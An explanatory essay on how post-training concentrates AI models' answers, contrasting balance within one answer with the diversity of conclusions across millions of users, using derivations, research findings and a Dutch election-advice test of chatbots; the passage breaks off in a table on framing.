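# Balanced answers and diverse conclusions: what happens when millions of people consult one AI model

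## Two properties of AI advice and why neither guarantees the other

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are chat services that run on such models, and people use them to write, look things up and get advice. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026.

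It is harder to say how many of those people want advice, because each source counts something different. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 44% use ChatGPT, 20% (roughly fifty million people) turn to chatbots for medical advice, and 10% for emotional support or advice. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) counted messages and classed 49% of them as "asking", meaning that the user wanted information or clarification to inform a decision. The most common topic was practical guidance, which was still among the leading uses in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) has the narrowest count, covering only conversations where people ask what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job or move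 halfway across the world. These made up about 6% of some 639,000 conversations, and about a quarter of that 6% concerned work and careers.

Someone with a question like that might once have asked a parent, or a colleague who had made a similar move, and the next person would have asked somebody else. *What happens when everyone asks the same consultant?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a handful of models replacing many separate consultants. Switching to a rival company's model may not restore much of the lost variety, since *Argument Collapse* (2026) found that models from different laboratories return to the same small set of arguments.

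Advice that one AI model gives to millions of people can be judged on two properties. Per-response balance is the degree to which one answer sets out the reasonable views on a question fairly. Population-level diversity is the spread of conclusions held by all the people who consulted a model on a question. Balance doesn't guarantee diversity, because people who all read a fair account and are free to decide for themselves may still reach the same conclusion. A wide spread of conclusions also doesn't show that anyone read a fair answer.

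### How a model produces an answer

Chatterji and colleagues describe a language model as a function from a string of words to a probability distribution over what comes next. The units are tokens, fragments of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. Software picks one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive picks t_1, t_2, t_3 and so on gives the probability of a whole answer y, given everything the model received, c:

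P(y | c) = p(t_1 | c) × p(t_2 | c, t_1) × p(t_3 | c, t_1, t_2) × …

Every possible answer to a question has some probability, and each request draws one answer. Suppose a thousand people send the same question about whether to move to a new city. If answers in favour of moving have a combined probability of 60%, about 600 people will read that they should move. If the combined probability is 99%, about 990 will. No single user can tell these two situations apart, because each sees only one answer.

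Developers set the probabilities in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a roadmap for AI that serves people with differing values, points out that this stage favours variety. If people on the internet answer a question in several ways, the model predicts best by giving each answer a probability proportional to how often it occurs. In post-training, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding it for responses that score well, often as graded by a second model. This procedure doesn't reward the model for keeping the original proportions.

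Sorensen and colleagues checked the effect on models of the time by comparing their answers to multiple-choice survey questions with those of real respondents. They measured the difference using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. For US respondents, the distance rose from 0.37 before post-training to 0.53 after it for one version of Meta's LLaMA2, and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma. Those models are now old, but *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) found that when models are simply asked a question on which survey respondents split, they still put too much probability on one option. Researchers call the general phenomenon mode collapse, and it has several causes, some of them in the human ratings that guide post-training.

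### From question to conclusion

Four symbols describe user i's consultation with the model. The view the user holds beforehand is x_i. The context c_i is everything the model receives: the wording of the question, the earlier conversation, any stored memory of the user and any standing instructions from the developer. The answer y_i is one draw from P(y | c_i), and the conclusion z_i is what the user thinks after reading it.

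x_i → c_i → y_i → z_i

There is also a direct route from x_i to z_i, because people may keep the view they came with. And x_i can influence the answer only to the extent that it shows in c_i. For example, asking "should I take a job in another city?" reveals almost nothing about x_i, but adding that the offer is a dream come true reveals a good deal.

Balance is a property of a single answer. A judge can assess it without knowing who else asked, though researchers disagree about what the judge should look for. A measure called OvertonScore counts the share of acceptable perspectives that an answer includes, so adding a missing one always raises the score. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) instead looks for approval from people on opposing sides of an issue, so an extra perspective can lower approval among people who dislike that perspective.

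Diversity is a property of the whole list z_1, z_2, …, z_n, and no single entry in the list has it. When conclusions are numbers, such as each person's estimated chance of moving, the natural measure is the variance. When they are categories, such as "take the job" and "decline it", entropy does the same work:

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

Here p_k is the share of people who reach conclusion k. An even split between two options has an entropy of 1 bit, an 80/20 split has 0.72 bits, and unanimity has 0 bits.

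Answer diversity, the spread of the y_i, is a separate quantity. It is by far the easiest to measure, since anyone can ask a model the same question a thousand times. The conclusions, z_i, are harder to measure. Anthropic acknowledges that its transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, so even a company with access to the conversations sees only c_i and y_i and has to guess at z_i.

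### Three kinds of pluralism

Much of the research on this subject uses a vocabulary from Sorensen and colleagues, who defined three ways in which a model can be pluralistic. Write M for the model and q for the query. They begin by separating correct answers, which someone can conclusively verify or on which the overwhelming majority of people agree, from reasonable ones. A reasonable answer has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it, or the agreement of a significant part of the population. If R is the set of reasonable pairings of query and answer, then the Overton window for a query is

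W(q) = {y : (q, y) ∈ R}

The name comes from political science, where it refers to the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. The three definitions are then:

- **Overton pluralism:** M(q) = W(q). The model gives all the reasonable answers, either as a set of responses or in one response that combines them.
- **Steerable pluralism:** for any attribute a in a chosen set A, such as a culture, a school of thought or a value, M(q, a) is a response that faithfully reflects a.
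- **Distributional pluralism:** for a chosen population G, P_M(y | q) = P_G(y | q) for every answer y. The model gives each answer as often as members of G would.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate the differences with a city that is considering more car-free streets. A model with Overton pluralism covers the case for broad expansion, for expansion with exemptions and for leaving things as they are. A steerable model, told to put access for people with limited mobility first, reasons coherently from that priority. If 50%, 30% and 20% of residents hold the three positions, a distributionally pluralistic model gives the three answers in those shares. Wu and Bodhwani stress that none of these properties can substitute for another. Sorensen and colleagues allow that the properties can conflict. A model that lists all three positions every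 time cannot also give each of them alone in the right proportions.

The definitions refer to a model, a query, a response, an attribute and a population, but not to z. The population G supplies a target for the model's output, and the formula doesn't cover what that output then does to people's opinions. Sorensen and colleagues do consider this effect, citing evidence that opinionated advice from models shifts users' judgements. They recommend Overton pluralism for advice because they expect weighing several views to encourage deliberation. That is a prediction about z, and a model can fully meet the definition even if the prediction fails.

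Tests built on the definitions have the same limit. OP-Bench, a benchmark for Overton pluralism, uses a judge to estimate whether a given user would feel that a response represents their view. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead has the judge check whether the response contains at least one perspective that matches the user's. Both versions compare y_i with x_i, the opinion the user already had. In neither does anyone read the answer and then make a decision. Wu and Bodhwani similarly argue that matching responses to survey data cannot establish whether users can discover alternative views, and that researchers need to study people interacting with the systems.

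### Where differences between answers come from

Suppose a researcher collects the answers that many users received and scores each one for how it leans, from 0 (decline the job) to 1 (take it). Let Y be the score of a randomly chosen user's answer and C that user's context. A standard identity, the law of total variance, splits the spread of the scores into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | C]) + E[Var(Y | C)]

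E[Y | C] is the average lean of answers to a given context, so Var(E[Y | C]) measures how much answers differ because users ask differently. Var(Y | C) is the spread of repeated answers to the same context, so E[Var(Y | C)] measures how much answers differ because sampling is random.

Suppose half the users mention a large pay rise and get answers that average 0.7, while the other half mention an ailing parent and get answers that average 0.3. The overall average is 0.5, and each group's average differs from it by 0.2, so the variance due to context is 0.2² = 0.04. If repeated answers to the same message have a standard deviation of 0.1, sampling adds 0.1² = 0.01. The total variance is then 0.05, four-fifths of which comes from differences in what users wrote.

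If everyone sends the same question without personal details, context contributes nothing to the variance. Answers then differ only by chance, and they differ little if post-training has concentrated the probabilities. Variation from context is also more useful to the person asking than variation from chance. An answer that changes because a user mentions an ailing parent reflects something in that person's life, though it may also just echo the mood in which they wrote. Random variation is unrelated to the user's circumstances, so a developer could raise Var(Y) by increasing the randomness without making anyone's advice fit them better.

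A score for lean also misses differences among perfectly balanced answers. These all score 0.5, so their variance is zero even if they raise different considerations and end in different ways. The identity still works, but to measure these differences the researcher has to apply it to another feature, such as whether the answer ends by asking the reader about regret.

And all of this concerns Y. Getting from there to conclusions takes an assumption about how people respond to advice. A simple one is that each person moves a fraction w of the way from their first view to the answer's, a fraction that psychologists call the weight of advice:

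z_i = (1 − w) x_i + w y_i

If everyone receives the same advice y and gives it weight w, then Var(Z) = (1 − w)² Var(X), where X and Z are people's views before and after the advice. With w = 0.5, the variance falls by three-quarters. This holds for any shared y, including a balanced 0.5, which draws both enthusiasts and sceptics towards the middle. It is doubtful that people treat a balanced answer as a vote for 50%, and the result also depends on what is measured. Someone who goes from 90% sure of moving to 70% sure will still move, so the variance of confidence can fall sharply while the split of decisions stays the same.

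### A thousand people and one job offer

Imagine that a thousand people each have an offer of a better-paid job in another city. Before they consult a model, 500 lean towards taking the job and 500 towards declining, so the entropy of their views is 1 bit. They all send the model the same short question. Suppose that anyone who gets an answer that goes against their leaning has a 60% chance of switching, and that nobody else switches. The 60% rate is invented and probably too high.

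**(a) The same one-sided answer.** Everyone reads that they should go, because career gains compound and a move is reversible. The answer omits the case for staying, so people who already wanted to go read nothing that might make them reconsider, and people with good reasons to stay do not find them there. Of the 500 who leaned towards declining, 300 switch, so 800 accept and 200 decline. If the advice has a flaw, the same flaw influenced all 300 people who switched.

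**(b) One-sided answers that differ at random.** Half of the thousand, chosen at random, read the case for going, and the other half read the case for staying. Each person is as badly served as before. But now 150 people switch to going and 150 to staying, so the group remains split 500 to 500. If moving turns out badly for a reason no one foresaw, 500 people will have moved instead of 800. This model also satisfies distributional pluralism exactly, since it gives each answer as often as the population would have.

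The total is unchanged, but three hundred people have changed their minds, just as many as when everyone read the same one-sided answer, and a random number decided the matter for them. Wu and Bodhwani construct a similar case with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer an option. A model that swaps the two figures matches the overall population exactly but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

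**(c) Everyone gets the same balanced answer, ending in the same question.** The answer fairly covers pay, prospects, friends, a partner's work, family duties and the cost of housing, and recommends nothing. It closes by suggesting that readers ask themselves which choice they would regret more in ten years. Each person is well served by any ordinary standard, and a reviewer would approve every one of the thousand answers.

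The group's split depends on that closing question. Suppose most people find it easier to imagine regretting a chance they passed up than one they took. The question then makes them more likely to go, 300 of those who leaned against going switch, and the group ends at 800 to 200, the same split the one-sided answer produced. If the question has a much weaker effect and only one in five of those who leaned against going switch, the split is 600 to 400. Entropy falls only slightly, to 0.97 bits, even though one person in ten has switched, all in the same direction.

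This need not happen. Someone with an ailing parent may find that thinking about regret gives them a strong reason to stay. If the question leads people to consider the particular facts of their own lives, their conclusions will remain diverse and may rest on better reasons than before. Either outcome can follow from a balanced answer.

**(d) Balanced answers that differ.** Everyone reads the same fair account, but the endings vary. Some readers get the question about regret, while others are asked who depends on them being nearby, or what an ordinary Tuesday would be like in each place. Each answer is still balanced, but each person sees only one of the possible questions. If half the endings push towards going and half towards staying, 150 people switch each way and the group stays at 500 to 500. Unlike with random one-sided answers, all 300 people who switched had read the opposing considerations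 first.

| What the thousand people receive | Balance of each answer | Who switches | Final split (take : decline) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Same one-sided answer | Low | 300 towards taking | 800 : 200 | 0.72 bits |
| (b) One-sided answers, varying at random | Low | 150 each way | 500 : 500 | 1 bit |
| (c) Same balanced answer, same test question | High | 300 towards taking | 800 : 200 | 0.72 bits |
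| (d) Balanced answers that vary | High | 150 each way | 500 : 500 | 1 bit |

Varied balanced answers produce the even split only if their endings favour opposite choices. If a model closed with any of four differently worded questions that all favoured going, its answers would look varied to anyone who sampled them, but the thousand people would still split 800 to 200.

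## Why one model gives many users nearly the same answer

In two of the job-offer scenarios, a thousand people sent the same question and all read the same answer. Chat models come close to this in practice. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested requests that call for an even spread over several options, and found that models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. On some of these requests, the model's raw score for the top option was more than 14 points above the alternatives. The scores are on a natural-log scale, so this gap means odds of over a million to one. Raising the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities, adds little variety. Doubling it would cut a 14-point gap to 7 points, which still means odds of about 1,100 to one.

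### How reward training concentrates the probabilities

Post-training accounts for much of this similarity. Developers use people's ratings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the score a person would give an answer. They then train the main model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Training for score alone could lead the main model to produce gibberish that happens to score well, so developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with.

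Take one question in one fixed context. Let p_ref(y) be the starting model's probability of giving answer y, r(y) the score of that answer, and p(y) its probability after training. The training aims to make this quantity as large as possible:

J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln[p(y) / p_ref(y)]

The first sum is the average score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when p equals p_ref and grows as p moves away from p_ref. β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

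To find the best p, define a new distribution

q(y) = p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln q(y) − β ln p_ref(y) + β ln Z. Put this into J, and the terms in p_ref cancel:

J(p) = β ln Z − β Σ p(y) ln[p(y) / q(y)]

The first term doesn't depend on p. The remaining sum is another KL divergence, this time between p and q, and it is never negative. J is therefore largest when the sum is zero, which happens only when p = q. The optimum is

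p(y) ∝ p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

For any two answers, Z cancels and the odds are

p(y₁)/p(y₂) = [p_ref(y₁)/p_ref(y₂)] × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

Suppose the model starts out equally likely to advise a user to take the job or to decline it. If the first answer scores 0.1 higher and β is 0.05, the odds become e² ≈ 7.4 to 1, or about 88% to 12%. At β = 0.1 the split would be 73 to 27, and at β = 0.02 more than 99 to 1. The odds grow exponentially with the score gap, so a slightly higher rating can make one answer far more common among users. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use the same 0.1 gap with β at 0.001, a value they describe as common. The higher-scoring answer becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

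Even with an accurate reward model and flawless training, the optimal model puts most of its probability on one answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this to the goal of maximising the average score, since any answer other than the top-scoring one lowers the average. The penalty counteracts this pressure but doesn't remove it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty keeps some probability on every answer the starting model could give, which rules out mode collapse under a strict definition. But that probability can be one in 10⁴³, which is so small that no user will ever see the answer.

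Equal scores don't even out the probabilities either. If r(y₁) = r(y₂), the exponential is 1 and the odds stay the same as in the starting model. If one answer was nine times rarer than the other, it will still be nine times rarer, whatever the value of β. To become equally likely, it would have to score higher by β ln 9, which is 0.11 when β is 0.05.

### Raters like familiar text

The derivation doesn't explain why two equally good answers would get different scores. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute the difference to the raters. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process, and tend to judge it truer and better. If raters respond to answers the same way, they will score an answer higher for typical wording and ideas, even when it is no better than the alternatives.

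Zhang and colleagues looked for this bonus in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They measured how typical each answer was by the probability that a base model, one that has only been through pre-training, assigned to its text. The more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated weight on typicality, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each ±0.07. Some of this weight could be deserved, because a clear, complete answer may be both more typical and more useful than an equally correct but muddled one.

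Adding the bonus to the reward gives r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln p_ref(y), and the optimum becomes

p(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^γ exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

When a question has many equally good answers, the more typical ones gain probability because the exponent γ is greater than 1. If two such answers start at 70% and 30% and γ is 3, they end at about 93% and 7%. The 3 is only an example. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from probabilities averaged per token, so one can't simply divide their figure by a developer's β.

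The reward model can also introduce differences. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests and compared the averages with scores from six reward models. Among answers that people liked about equally, the correlation between human and model scores was much weaker than in the full set. Some weakening is inevitable, because correlations shrink when the items being compared differ little. But training exponentially amplifies differences in score, whether they are real or accidental.

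### How balance and sameness can share a cause

The same arithmetic can favour balanced answers. In an invented example, people rate three answers to a contested question from 0 to 1. One answer argues for, one argues against, and one sets out both sides. The raters are evenly split. They give 1 to the answer they agree with and 0 to the opposite one, so each one-sided answer averages 0.5. Everyone finds the balanced answer decent if a little unsatisfying, and gives it 0.7.

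If the three answers start with equal probability and β is 0.05, the both-sides answer's lead of 0.2 makes it exp(0.2/0.05) = e⁴ ≈ 54.6 times as likely as either one-sided answer after training. Its share is 54.6/(54.6 + 1 + 1), or about 96%, and each one-sided answer gets less than 2%. Of a thousand people asking this question, about 965 would get the both-sides answer, compared with about 333 before training. The same set of ratings makes individual responses more balanced and reduces the diversity of answers across users.

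How much the both-sides answer dominates depends on its lead in the average ratings. If it averaged 0.55, it would get only 58% of the probability, and at 0.45 it would get 16%. The way developers collect ratings also matters. Many ask raters only to pick the better of two answers. If a one-sided answer is compared with the both-sides answer, the half of raters who agree with the one-sided answer would pick it, and the rest would pick the both-sides answer. The two would tie, because these choices don't record how strongly each rater feels. If raters choose less consistently when two answers seem close, the both-sides answer regains some of its lead, because the raters who pick it have the clearer preference.

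*Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) offers limited further evidence for this. It gave models a free choice between "Yes", "No" and "Maybe", and found that "Maybe" came up disproportionately across models. But a one-word choice is very different from a considered answer about someone's career, and the same benchmark found that models favored option C merely because of its label.

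The 96% also covers many possible texts, since balanced answers can differ in their considerations, order and endings. Raters may have no other reason to prefer one of these versions, in which case they favor the more typical one. A model can therefore learn first to give both sides and then to do so in one familiar way.

### How alike the answers are

In the best-known measurement, Jiang and colleagues took 100 requests with no single right answer, such as "Write a metaphor about time", from real chat logs and collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models. They used another program to convert every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then compared the embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have nothing in common.

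When one model answered the same request fifty times, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same nine words when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Randomly paired answers from the whole pool scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of these pairs answer different requests, so they share no topic, vocabulary or format. Jiang and colleagues describe this range as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer baseline in answers from 43 of the original models. They paired answers to the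 same request that expressed different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers decided which ideas were different.

Answering the same request explains much of the reported similarity, but not all of it. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs of answers with different ideas did.

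Schaeffer and colleagues also used a language model, rather than embeddings, to label what each metaphor compared time to. The original paper described two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver", but 90.2% of the original answers mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned anything to do with weaving. Among 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% mentioned a river. Less common images included pickpockets, glaciers and candles, and many of these came from answers that gave several metaphors. Of the 617 answers that gave only one, 85.1% chose the river. The critique thus corrects the original paper's description of two clusters but confirms that one idea dominates, at least on this topic. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

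Neither study has a human baseline. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and a thousand people might also choose it more often than anything else. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models and left them out. The 85% figure is enough to tell whether a model's users receive the same answer, but not whether they receive less variety than they would have got by asking other people. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that, depending on the model and the dataset, outputs can even be more varied than the human answers they are meant to match.

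### Where in training the variety disappears

The derivation concerns training on rewards, which is usually the last stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, examined how each stage affects the diversity of answers. They used Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish copies from every stage of training. For 13 of these copies and 15 tasks, they drew 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

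Two versions, Think and Instruct, went through the usual three training stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. In reinforcement learning, it earns rewards for answers that a program can check. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, while Instruct answers directly. A third version, RL-Zero, skipped the first two stages.

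| Version | Change in supervised fine-tuning | Change in preference training | Change in reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 points | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | stage skipped | stage skipped | −7 | 93% |

Both full versions lost about two-thirds of the base model's variety, most of it before any training with rewards began. Think's variety fell furthest in the first stage, when it was trained on some 2.3 million examples written by only two other models. Instruct was trained on a wider mix of sources and kept more variety at that stage, but then lost more in preference training. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data influence when and how sharply variety falls, but that the final level is much the same.

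RL-Zero doesn't fit a simple reading of the formula. Its training had no penalty, so at the optimum only top-scoring answers would survive, yet it kept 93% of its variety. The formula describes that optimum, and a real training run can stop well short of it. RL-Zero's rewards also came largely from tasks such as mathematics and coding, which give little direct reason to favour one story or opinion over another. This variety came with lower quality. RL-Zero models solved 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first try, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

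Part of the lost variety was wrong answers. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss came from wrong answers disappearing and how much from right answers becoming more alike. Right answers becoming more alike accounted for less than 10% of the loss on one set of programming problems, but 83% on a test of following precise instructions. Researchers can't make this distinction for questions of value, because nobody can mark the answers right or wrong, and these questions were among the tasks where variety fell most. On PRISM, a collection of conversations about contested topics, Think lost 78% of its variety.

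*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Sonia Murthy, Tomer Ullman and Jennifer Hu, which found that post-training reduced models' conceptual diversity, including in the colours they associate with words. No colour is the correct one for a word like "Tuesday", so error removal can't explain the narrowing in those associations.

A reader who compares a few answers may not notice any of this, because answers can become more alike in meaning while their wording becomes more varied. When Think wrote stories, the measured variety of its wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 during training, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The measure of meaning shows that answers have moved closer together, but not which viewpoints have disappeared. On PRISM, Think's answers kept contradicting one another even as they converged, and Karouzos and colleagues could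 not tell whether the contradictions reflected a range of positions or inconsistency.

Fortier and colleagues trace the sameness even earlier, to before fine-tuning. They too found that most of it was in place after supervised fine-tuning, so they tested whether fine-tuning had created it. They fine-tuned a small base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on 950 general examples and 30 that demonstrated the format of a metaphor. None of the 30 used the five topics in the test or the images that models usually attach to them. The model still favoured one image for four of the five topics, so it can't have learned those preferences from the new examples.

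Next they tried to make the model favour a different metaphor. With one added example that compared time to a sandwich, the model did not adopt the comparison and used a river in 48% of its metaphors about time. It adopted the sandwich only after five to seven copies of the example. Finally, they left the base model unchanged and varied only the text before the sentence it had to complete. With a plain introduction, its images for time were varied and included a rubber band and a worm. When the introduction began "Sure! Happy to help.", 87% of the metaphors used a river.

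These experiments cover five metaphor topics and use very few training examples, so they are weak evidence about how full-scale fine-tuning affects advice. Still, they fit the findings of Karouzos and colleagues better than one might expect. The starting probabilities p_ref depend on the context, and a base model was trained on text by many kinds of people in many situations. In a context that resembles a helpful assistant talking, its probabilities are already concentrated on a narrow range of responses. Fine-tuning makes every conversation resemble that context, and training on ratings then concentrates the probabilities further.

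### Models compared with a web search

For most people, the practical alternative to asking a model is looking something up. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two, testing 27 models on 155 topics. Some topics were general, such as democracy or nuclear weapons, and others concerned people and events from 12 countries. Each model answered 200 differently worded requests about each topic. The researchers used a language model to split the 1.7 million responses into about 70 million separate claims, then grouped claims that meant the same thing.

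Variety is measured as the exponential of the entropy of these groups, which gives an effective number of claims. A score of 1,000 means that the pool is as varied as one with 1,000 equally common claims. The top 40 Google results for each topic were scored the same way. They averaged 3,110, while the highest-scoring model, OpenAI's GPT-5, averaged 2,621, so search was about 19% more varied. The real gap is at least that large, because the method used to equalise the samples lowered the score for search.

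Contrary to the gloomier accounts, newer models made more varied claims than older ones in every family except Qwen. GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3 showed the largest increases between generations. However, larger models were less varied than smaller ones of the same generation. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and so repeat the same material more consistently. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so it can't show whether later ones have closed the gap.

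The measure counts false claims as well as true ones, so a model that invented things would score well. It also describes a whole pool of text, not any one person's experience of it. Someone who reads one web page may come across fewer viewpoints than someone who reads a model's summary, but search exposes the population to more variety because readers open different pages by different authors.

The models' claims also matched the English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language Wikipedia for five of the eight countries that Wright and colleagues could check. The reverse was not true for any of the eight.

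### Do different users get different answers?

Most of the measurements so far repeat the same request, whereas real users describe their own situations. Everything in the derivation depends on the context c, so the optimum is really

p(y | c) ∝ p_ref(y | c) exp(r(c, y)/β)

The model's most likely answer depends on the context. If that answer differs between users, the same sharpening that makes the model's repeated answers to one person more alike can make its answers to different people less similar.

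In the earlier example, half the users mention a large pay rise and half an ailing parent. Before training, the model is equally likely to tell anyone "go" or "stay". On the same scale from 0 to 1, the variance of the answers is 0.25, all of it due to chance. Now suppose raters score "go" 0.1 higher for the first group and "stay" 0.1 higher for the second. With β at 0.05, the trained model says "go" to the first group 88% of the time and to the second group 12% of the time. The total variance is still 0.25, but 0.145 of it, or 58%, now comes from what people wrote, so the advice fits their lives better.

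This works only if the rewards depend on what users write. If raters prefer the same cautious, familiar answer whatever the circumstances, that answer gets nearly the same reward for every user, and training pushes the model towards giving it to everyone.

A small experiment shows an extreme case of the second kind. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) examined a model trained with reinforcement learning to discover users' preferences by asking questions. Eight simulated users, including a violin maker, an artist and a doctor, wanted quite different explanations of the same medical problem. The model asked all eight the same three questions in the same order. It had no information about the users before the first question, but it could have adapted the second and third to their replies. The model was a comparison method in a research paper, not a chatbot in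 public use, so the result shows that reward training can produce such behaviour but not how common it is.

Rewording a request without adding anything about oneself seems to do little to vary the answer. Jiang and colleagues found that paraphrases of the same request still produced answers with identical phrases. Adding information to the context does more. When Wright and colleagues gave models passages from web pages to draw on, the effective number of claims rose by about 70%, with the largest gain on topics where the pages themselves were varied. Web passages are not personal details, but both reach the model through its context, and the result shows that a post-trained model can still produce varied answers when its inputs vary.

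Before the general election of 29 October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority ran what amounts to a test of personal context on the chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok. According to Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025), the authority created 1,500 fictitious voters with different policy preferences and asked the chatbots which three parties suited each voter best. It compared the results with those of Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established online tools that match voters to parties by their positions.

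Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), the authority's own announcement, reports that the top recommendation in more than 56% of cases was either the PVV, a far-right party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, a green-left alliance. For one chatbot the figure was over 80%. Other parties hardly ever came first, and four of them, including the Christian Democrats, were practically invisible even when an invented voter's positions matched theirs perfectly, according to a summary from the University of Amsterdam (2025). The two parties' high share therefore did not just reflect the voters' positions. The chatbots were giving people the same answer, and for many of them it was wrong. The authority retested the same four chatbots before later municipal elections and found that they systematically overlooked local parties, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator warns AI chatbots ignore local parties ahead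 of municipal elections*.

Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) put the PVV's share of recommendations at 30% and GroenLinks-PvdA's at 25%. The chatbots directed right-leaning voters to the PVV and left-leaning voters to GroenLinks-PvdA. Personal context was enough to place a voter on the left or right, but much of the difference between voters on the same side was lost. Scoring the recommendations from left to right would therefore show a great deal of variation, most of it due to context, even though voters heard about very few parties.

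## How balanced answers can share one framing

A balanced answer can be as narrow as the Dutch chatbots' recommendations. It may treat both sides fairly and still give everyone who asks the same considerations, in the same order, with the same closing advice. This shared framing can push many readers in one direction, as the question about regret did in the job-offer example.

The best-known evidence that wording alone can change a choice is a 1981 study by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second carried a one-in-three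 chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. The programmes were the same, but only 22% of this group chose the first. *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023) gave a problem of this kind to three language models, and all three chose a different programme when the wording changed, though an updated model later answered consistently.

Balanced answers usually differ in content as well as wording, and the older research on news is more useful for studying such differences. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw (1972) asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most in the 1968 presidential campaign. The voters' ranking almost exactly matched how much attention the news media gave each issue. McCombs and Shaw called this agenda-setting, the idea that the press may have little influence over which side people take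 on an issue but a great deal over which issues they think about. The match could also have arisen because editors followed their readers. But Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder later edited television broadcasts to add stories on a chosen problem, and viewers came to rate that problem as more important. *Reactive Writers* (2026) applies the same idea to AI writing assistants, which it calls "algorithmic agenda-setting technologies".

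### Where a push can sit

The closing question is only one part of an answer that can push the reader toward a choice. The table describes two invented answers about the job offer, and a reviewer could judge either one balanced.

| Part of the answer | Version that favours going | Version that favours staying |
|---|---|---|
| Considerations listed | Pay, prospects, new experiences; friends, housing costs | Pay, prospects; friends, housing costs, a partner's work |
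| Consideration left out | How many people who move for work later move back | What the current job will offer in five years |
| Order | Opens with the offer | Opens with the life the user would leave |
| How the question is divided | Three headings about work, one about home | One heading about work, three about home |
| How strongly each side is put | "You will earn more" against "you may miss your friends" | "You may earn more" against "you will have to rebuild your social life" |
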